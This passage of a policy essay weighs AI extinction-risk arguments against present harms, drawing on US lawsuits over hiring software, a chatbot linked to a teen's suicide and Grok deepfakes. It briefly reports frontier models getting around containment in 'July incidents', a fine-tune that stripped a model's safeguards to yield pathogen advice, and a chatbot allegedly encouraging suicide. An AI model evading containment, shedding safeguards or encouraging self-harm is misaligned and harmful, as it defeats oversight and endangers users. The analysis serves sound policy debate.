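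In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI risk, and to sort the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current technology can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

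In debates about AI companions, by contrast, speakers often disagreed about values and definitions, such as whether a relationship with a machine counts as real human connection. This contrast is some evidence against the idea that people who worry about extinction simply have different moral priorities from those who do not. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer at least one unstated premise in about three-quarters of the arguments. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers.

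If the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, new evidence should be able to reduce it, but in practice this has been slow. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts from opposing sides spent months examining each other's reasons and hardly moved closer to agreement. Evidence about today's models leaves room for disagreement about much more powerful ones, and someone who expects sudden changes in ability will not be much reassured by years of good behaviour.

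### Why past frequencies cannot settle the question

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because it has never happened. Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the risk was small, because people can only look back if humanity has survived.

Even without this problem, a few safe years would be very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability of extinction from AI is a constant *p*, the chance of surviving three years is (1 − *p*)³. That chance stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 63 per cent, so by the usual statistical standard, three years of survival cannot rule out any annual risk below that level. Lowering this limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Assuming a constant risk is also unrealistic, since the AI systems of 2030 may have little in common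 with those of 2023.

Researchers therefore have to base a probability on judgement. One way is to estimate the probability of each step in an argument such as Carlsmith's, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the results. Differences between estimates compound when multiplied. Someone who gives each of the six steps 80 per cent arrives at about 26 per cent, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent arrives at less than 2 per cent. Reasonable people who have read the same research could disagree this much. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

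Experiments can still change the estimate for a single step, and they are most useful when people say beforehand how a result would change their minds. Parry and colleagues did this for a biological catastrophe, which they defined as an outbreak in 2028 that people cause accidentally or deliberately and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the results of the Cambridge trial. It would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat with newer models found that AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent. These figures are judgements too, but a new trial could change them within a year. Researchers have not agreed on any comparable experiment for extinction through loss of control.

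## Why do critics want the law to put present harms first?

Critics who want the law to begin with present harms can point to people who have already gone to court, whereas forecasts of catastrophe depend on judgements about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Since the start of 2025, American judges and officials have acted on complaints about hiring software, a chatbot and sexual deepfakes. No court has given a final judgment in these disputes, but the early rulings indicate how far existing law reaches.

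### Three disputes in American courts

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that every one of them rejected him. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a program had made them. HR Dive reports that he sued Workday in February 2023 under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

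Mobley relies on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it produces worse results for a protected group, so he does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs want to show statistically significant differences in outcomes. Suppose a program passed on 30 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 20 per cent of older ones. In a large enough sample, that gap would be evidence of disparate impact even if the program had no access to dates of birth, since it could have learned to give lower scores for something that correlates with age, such as a long career. The defendant could still win by showing that a reasonable factor other than age explains the gap.

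In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed part of the complaint in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and let the rest go ahead. In May 2025 she approved a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants to join. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts cited by Workday had ruled the other way.

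In June she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be held liable for its own conduct under this law, whether or not the employers who use its software are liable.

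By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday has asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse a much larger class action. It argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Lin will hold a hearing in March 2027. Workday calls the claims false and says that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools consider only qualifications. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

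In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports her main allegations, that a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had sexualised conversations with Setzer, who was already struggling with his mental health, and encouraged him to take his own life. Tech Policy Press lists negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices among her claims. She also relied on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised the chatbots' memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

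On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims go ahead. Character.AI had argued that strict liability applies only to tangible goods and that a chatbot is software. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes how Conway rejected the argument. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as an extension of cases about addictive social media, in which judges considered how a platform works rather than whether it is a physical object.

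Conway also kept Google in the case. Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology as Google engineers, and Google had given the company access to its cloud computing. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her view that this supported Garcia's theory of substantial participation.

The hardest question was whether the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it does. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. No jury or appeals court had examined these questions when the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case.

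In the deepfake dispute, the images themselves are evidence of the harm. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. On 16 January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He invoked the state's public decency laws and a law on deepfake pornography that had taken effect two weeks earlier (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Such a letter sets out the government's position but is not a legal ruling. xAI had changed its policies by the time Bonta sent it, but Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026) cites reports that Grok was still undressing real people in April.

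Minnesota passed a law in May that bans apps and websites that generate such images. The state can seek up to $500,000 from a company, and victims can claim damages. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it restricts far more speech than necessary. Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law then, and in September he declined to block it for the duration of the lawsuit. He noted that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. He has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

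Women depicted in the images have brought a proposed class action against xAI in California. Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, reports that a federal judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that xAI has sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. The women want xAI to pay for what its product does, while xAI blames the user in its own suit.

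### Observed harms and conjectured ones

One reason to start with cases like these is that people can observe present harms, while human extinction is a conjecture. Four researchers from Google and two Montreal universities made this *evidence argument* in the magazine Noema in 2023, responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and want some research on that risk to continue, but they deny that it ranks with pandemics and nuclear war.

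Critics argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that greater intelligence was not the deciding factor. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, for instance, probably helped to kill off many species more intelligent than plants by altering the atmosphere. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligence that killed everyone would lose those supplies unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a *checkpoint*, a visible sign that the danger is growing while people can still intervene. Giving AI control over weapons of mass destruction would be another.

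The checkpoints are useful because legislators can use them to see what evidence should change the critics' minds. But the argument assumes that a dangerous system would care about its own survival. A system could help a terrorist spread a pathogen without being able to run a chip factory afterwards. Richards and colleagues would class that as misuse, which they agree could cause mass death. Much of the case for catastrophic-risk law therefore survives their argument against prioritising extinction.

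The argument also assumes that people would stop at a checkpoint. Competition may keep them from stopping, as the AI companies' employees warned in their July letter. A law could force companies to stop, but a legislature would need to pass it before companies reached the checkpoint, while the danger still looked hypothetical.

The best reply to the evidence argument is that extinction would be so severe and irreversible that even a small chance of it matters. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a harm counts as infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so it outweighs everything else. Richards and colleagues are right that a legislature cannot set priorities that way.

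However, the reply also works with finite numbers. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths. This figure is only as reliable as the forecast, and the benefit of a law is limited to the part of the risk it removes. Even so, the figure is large enough to justify some spending.

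Richards and colleagues add that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could end civilisation. The comparison supports their argument less than they suppose, because astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids that come near the Earth and calculated their paths. Governments therefore have good grounds for thinking a collision unlikely in the near future, whereas nobody has comparable measurements for AI.

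Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis makes a newer version of the evidence argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025. El Louadi (2025) responds to two publications of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He classes lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as speculative ones. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines in an accelerating cycle. El Louadi writes that nobody has seen this happen in the sixty years since, and that this should make people more sceptical.

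How much more sceptical we should be depends on what each side had predicted. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it was more likely under one than the other. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century, so its absence counts against his forecast. But someone who expects the cycle to begin once AI can do a researcher's job predicted nothing unusual for 1975 or 2005, so sixty years without it are barely evidence against that view.

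El Louadi also argues that progress is becoming harder. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, and harder tests would be a fairer measure of progress.

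His division between observed and speculative risks is also less clear than it looks. His evidence for the job losses is an estimate that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", which is a forecast. The court cases also rely on inference. Mobley was rejected for jobs, but Workday disputes the inference that he was discriminated against. No court found that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Only with the deepfakes is there little doubt about either the harm or the tool that caused it. Still, a judge can order Workday to hand over its data and let experts test the software, while nobody can run an equivalent test on a machine that does not exist.

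Both works predate the events of 2026. In his table, El Louadi wrote "none observed" beside misalignment of a superintelligence. That remains true, but in the July incidents ordinary frontier models did things their developers had not intended. He also wrote that people controlled every stage of AI improvement. By late 2026, AI was helping to speed up that work. Neither development amounts to a runaway machine, but they mean that a legislator can no longer treat every part of the argument for extinction risk as untested theory.

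### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in 2023 why the people building AI and profiting from it were leading the warnings about it. In an essay for Undark, he accepted that most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere, but he saw two ways the warning served the industry.

Calo thinks talk of extinction costs companies little. To fix biased or inaccurate products, protect workers or cut energy use, a company has to use money and staff time that its shareholders would rather not spend. He predicted that to "mitigate the risk of extinction", it would only have to publish vague papers, attend workshops and donate to friendly laboratories. The warning is also good advertising, because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful, and businesses that do not adopt it will fear falling behind. Governments may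 fear the same and decide not to let regulation slow them down in a race with China.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had made a related argument that March, in a reply to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms of AI come from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it, and that describing the machine as a powerful mind obscures those choices. They wanted companies to disclose how they build their systems, and wanted the law to prevent the exploitation of workers. El Louadi took the power argument further in 2025, claiming that dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law.

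That last claim is too strong. The heads of Google and xAI have both publicly warned about AI's dangers, yet both companies have lost rulings in court. Conway kept Google as a defendant in Garcia's case, and Frank twice refused to suspend Minnesota's law for xAI.

Many of the warnings also come from people with no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio works at a university, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before publishing his warning. Calo could answer that academics gain prestige when their subject sounds important. But if prestige can explain any expert's warning, legislators can't use the power argument to tell true warnings from false ones, and they need to examine the evidence either way.

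The companies' record on actual bills is more informative. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies talk about catastrophe because they want catastrophic-risk laws, and it fits Calo's prediction better. A company that signs a statement with no legal content and then fights a binding bill gets the prestige without the legal obligations. Calo noted that Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome.

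Some later proposals are harder to dismiss as empty talk. For example, the speed limits that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would bind his own company.

Calo, Gebru and Bender made their statements when AI models mostly answered questions. Calo wrote that there was "no obvious path" from those models to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. The models in the July incidents got around some efforts, which weakens that premise, but his point about companies' motives does not depend on it. Alexandra Reeve Givens's position in the September 2026 debate keeps the critics' concern for present victims and does not depend on the larger dangers being imaginary.

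### Who gets a say?

The *fairness argument* is that the people AI already harms have the least influence over the rules. In 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors gave examples, including migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies use without payment, and gig workers. Few such people get to brief heads of government, while the AI company employees who signed the July letter drew wide press coverage.

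The Grok litigation illustrates the imbalance. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, xAI asked a judge to make the women reveal their names. He refused, finding that they reasonably feared threats and retaliation. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexually explicit images of her, and xAI sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service by choosing the wrong court. *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that in October a Texas judge let the company's suit continue. A person without money or a public profile might well give up at that point.

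Yet some victims get quick results. Minnesota's Senate passed the deepfake law unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it. Job applicants have fared worse. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, had earlier supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency later deleted that guidance. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the order, the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. The fairness argument is therefore much stronger for discrimination, which is statistical and hard to see, than for a fabricated photograph,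 which a legislator can understand at once.

People worried about extinction can reply that its victims would have even less say. Nobody in Bolivia or Chad chose the race between American and Chinese laboratories, and people not yet born cannot vote or sue. Poor people would also be least able to protect themselves from an engineered epidemic. This is a good reason to count those interests, but it has a weakness that Garcia's claim does not. Future generations, unlike her, cannot tell senators what they want or correct anyone who misrepresents them, so advocates of almost any policy can claim their support.

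### A victim, a defendant and a remedy

Courts are good at dealing with harms that have happened because they can identify who suffered, who was responsible and what that person or company should pay or change. Critics who make this *legal argument* say a future superintelligence gives courts no such harm to start from. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, posted in September 2026 that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) quotes her warning that debates about new legal regimes should not distract from existing law. When Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed, Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to go to court.

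The argument is sound, but the three disputes show how much work it leaves to the victims. Many applicants never learn that software screened them, and experts quoted by Boursorama think this may explain why so few have sued. Mobley had to infer it from the time of his rejections. Workday also disputes responsibility, pointing to the employers who use its tools. Courts are slow as well. By the hearing in March 2027, four years will have passed since Mobley sued, with no trial on whether the software discriminates, and Workday may have changed the product by the time anyone finds out.

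Some harms cannot be repaired. The settlement cannot give Garcia her son back, and damages do not delete copies of a deepfake from strangers' computers. The law has to address such harms before they happen, and some laws on present harms do. Minnesota, for example, bans the service that makes the images rather than relying only on victims to sue afterwards.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a catastrophe. A developer could not compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed millions, and after human extinction there would be no plaintiff and no court. But a court could enforce a duty to test and secure models before release without waiting for anyone to die. The July attack on Hugging Face also had a known victim and a known developer. The legal argument therefore supports suing over harms that money can repair, but it is not a reason to oppose safety duties for irreparable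 harms.

### Critics who want little new law

Some writers share these critics' impatience with talk of extinction but not their wish for stronger regulation. In an essay published after the July incidents, the American writer Michael Lind compares the alarm about AI to panic over Covid and warns that rushed regulation is bad regulation. He believes that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with any threat from AI, and he rejects a comprehensive AI statute. He also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because self-regulation has succeeded mostly in fields where little can go wrong for the public.

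Lind argues mainly that there is no single thing called AI to regulate. He sees it as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks the rules for each field should govern its use there. Garcia's case supports him up to a point, since Conway applied ordinary product liability law to a chatbot. Mobley's suit likewise relies on discrimination laws that long predate today's hiring software.

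Lind's approach fits deepfakes less well. Bonta relied partly on a law only two weeks old, and Minnesota wrote another. Lind could call these modifications of existing law, but if a ban on a whole class of software counts as a modification, his view is hard to distinguish from that of the critics who want new rules. Regulation by field also works less well for a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, before any hospital or bank has used it.

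He presents Khan and Trump as allies in this position. Trump wrote that the existing justice system could deal with bad uses of AI "very easily". But Khan also wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which does not support opposing new regulation. Calo asked for "meaningful guardrails", and Gebru and Bender asked for disclosure requirements. A legislator who cites Khan, Calo, Gebru or Bender as a reason to pass no AI law has misread them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the extinction scenario but want governments to spend heavily on resilience.

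## Must lawmakers choose between the two kinds of risk?

Some critics of the extinction warnings make the *distraction claim*, that the warnings do harm by diverting time and money from people whom AI already hurts. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its statement that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive". The critics' other arguments concern how well founded the warnings are and whose interests they serve. The distraction claim is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

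The claim has two versions. In the public-opinion version, people who hear about extinction risk worry less about discrimination, fraud or deepfakes. In the legislative version, lawmakers pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms because they spend limited time, staff and money on catastrophic risks. Either could be true without the other. For example, voters might stay worried about deepfakes while a committee spends its whole year on superintelligence.

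### What the survey experiments found

The best test of the public-opinion version is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

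In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

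The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harms. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce it. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

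This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of seeing such headlines for years. The rating scales also let participants give every harm a ten, whereas a legislature has to decide what to take up first. None of the experiments sampled lawmakers. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title when she said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

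No direct replication seems to have appeared since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but the survey measured views on existential risk, so it could not detect a loss of concern about anything else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on the public. They conclude that talk of extinction has not mobilised people for long, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction holds the public's attention less well than these other concerns do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

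### Have legislatures neglected present harms?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divide the distraction claim into four alleged effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's arrival explains both the investment and the concern about extinction.

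The paper's main example on legislation is California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. He objected in part that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. Risto Uuk works for FLI, which campaigns on extinction risk, so a reader might discount the paper's conclusion, but Newsom's decisions are on the public record.

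They prove less than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. Legislators still spent time on a bill that never took effect, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction, though they find little sign that it has.

State legislatures as a whole have worked on present harms. Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The subjects included deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state bills, found that most of this legislation does not regulate how AI systems are built. Even so, states might have passed more laws on present harms without the talk of extinction.

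Supporters of laws on present harms and supporters of laws on catastrophic risks may be losing more to common opponents than to each other. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination, with a weaker law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the old law. In Utah, a 2026 bill on frontier AI, aimed largely at catastrophic harms, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The same administration thus opposed both measures.

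The legislative version is more plausible for Congress, which rarely passes major technology laws. If it passes only one AI statute in the next few years, whatever that statute leaves out may have to wait a long time.

### The false-choice argument

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers do not have to choose between present and existential risks. They say serious AI harms, present or future, call for oversight at every major stage of a model's life: design, training, deployment and later modification.

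Decisions made during design and training can cause both kinds of harm. Amazon's hiring algorithm marked down women because it was trained on data from a period when the company mostly hired men. Training also gives a model knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Before deployment, a developer can use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for abusive answers also learn how easily a user can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

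Later modification can undo earlier safety work. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model. The original model had refused to help a user who wanted to release the 1918 influenza virus, and the modified one gave step-by-step advice. A similar modification could remove a safeguard against sexual images of real people. A regulator who checked only the original model would miss both problems.

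The professors also argue that once a legislature has regulated present harms, amending that law to meet new dangers is easier than starting from nothing. They add that fear of catastrophe can win support from people who would not otherwise care much about privacy or discrimination. As an analogy, they suggest that people who recognise the long-term risks of climate change are also likely to recognise its immediate harms. The analogy is about how people form opinions, so it is weak evidence that two groups could agree on the text of one bill.

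Arbel and colleagues argue that a common core of regulation would help address both kinds of risk, and that work on one need not impede work on the other. They acknowledge that some worthwhile rules address only one kind, and they do not want every rule to cover AI as a whole.

### Which measures serve both aims?

Applying the argument to six common proposals gives mixed results. "Catastrophe" in the table covers catastrophic and existential risk.

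| Measure | Does it reduce present harms? | Does it reduce the risk of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if harm to individuals counts as an incident | Yes, if developers must also report incidents during internal testing |
| Outside audits | Yes, if auditors examine the products people use | Yes, if auditors test for dangerous abilities and weak containment |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if it covers reports of ordinary harms | Yes, if it covers dangers that have not yet caused harm |
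| Liability | Yes, by compensating victims and deterring carelessness | Partly, because no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Compute licensing | Little, because small models can do much of the harm | Yes, while dangerous models need very large training runs |
| Bias testing | Yes, for discrimination | Little |

Incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection can address both kinds of risk, but only if the legislature writes them that way. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's failed HB 286, for example, would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, a child protection plan. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The same state office would have received reports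 of a model escaping its test environment and, depending on the definition of an incident, of a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm.

Yet HB 286 covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Workday's recruiting software would fall outside such a law unless Workday trained a model of that size itself. Discrimination is also hard to report as an incident, because it shows up only in statistics. For hiring software, requiring bias tests would achieve more than requiring incident reports.

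Incident reporting can also fail for the other kind of risk. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the July breach of Hugging Face to the European Commission's AI Office. The paper also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. A reporting law that applies only to products on the market may not cover an accident during a company's own tests.

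Liability for present harms can also help prevent larger ones. Arbel and colleagues argue that lawsuits can expose a faulty system before it does widespread damage. By that reasoning, Garcia's suit over her son's death would have some value as a warning about future chatbots.

Compute licensing and bias testing each serve essentially one aim. A licensing law alone would do little for a woman whose neighbour uses a small image model to make a fake nude from her photograph, and a bias-testing law alone would do little about engineered pathogens. Those who call the choice a false one are right that a country can have both laws, but each law needs its own majority, so one may pass without the other.

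### Can smaller harms add up to an existential one?

Tokson and colleagues treat present and future harms as separate problems with some common remedies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that separation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a *decisive* route to existential catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an *accumulative* one. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

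She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which society collapses though no single AI system intended or caused it. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and disinformation turns the resulting protests into lasting unrest. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

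Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a similar argument earlier, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), where they wanted discussions of existential risk to include the less powerful AI systems that already existed. Kasirzadeh adds a mechanism from systems analysis, in which a disturbance spreads through connected institutions, feedback amplifies it, and the whole system changes abruptly once it passes a threshold. Engineers have observed such cascades in electricity grids.

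One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, and countries can also use their connections to send food, money and vaccines to places in trouble. She gives no probability and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis is a coherent possibility that relies on inference at least as much as the takeover scenario does.

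It still gives a legislator who cares mainly about extinction a reason to support laws against disinformation and to protect power grids. It also suggests that regulators of finance, energy and the media should share data, because each could miss a danger that builds up across their fields. But Kasirzadeh herself says it doesn't make every present harm a step towards extinction. A girl whose classmates make sexual images of her deserves protection whether or not civilisation is at stake.

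### Where the aims conflict

Some measures against catastrophe would make present harms worse or harder to discover. Restricting open-weight release is a partial example. Tokson and colleagues say rules on immediate harms might deter open-source development, and they count this as an advantage. People harmed by deepfakes might agree, but researchers who suspect a model of bias could no longer test it without the company's permission. A law that restricted only the most capable open models would preserve most of that research but would do little against deepfakes.

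The conflict over concentrated power is more serious. If only a few licensed companies may train the strongest models, a regulator can watch them closely, but customers, workers and governments come to depend on those companies. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control similar to nuclear nonproliferation, and accumulative risks for many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors, and she proposes combining the two. But in her scenario, a handful of technology conglomerates control AI, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. A licensing law could therefore reduce the danger of a takeover while adding to the inequality that makes an accumulative collapse more likely. To limit this, a legislature could combine licences with competition rules and guaranteed access for smaller firms.

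Secrecy causes a similar problem. An auditor who finds out how a model helps with a pathogen should not publish the details, but one who finds that hiring software rejects older applicants should publish the figures, since applicants need them to sue. A single confidentiality rule would get one of these cases wrong. The law could require publication by default and let a regulator withhold specific passages that would help an attacker. Companies would then have an incentive to describe embarrassing findings as dangerous, so someone outside the company would have to check each request to withhold a passage.

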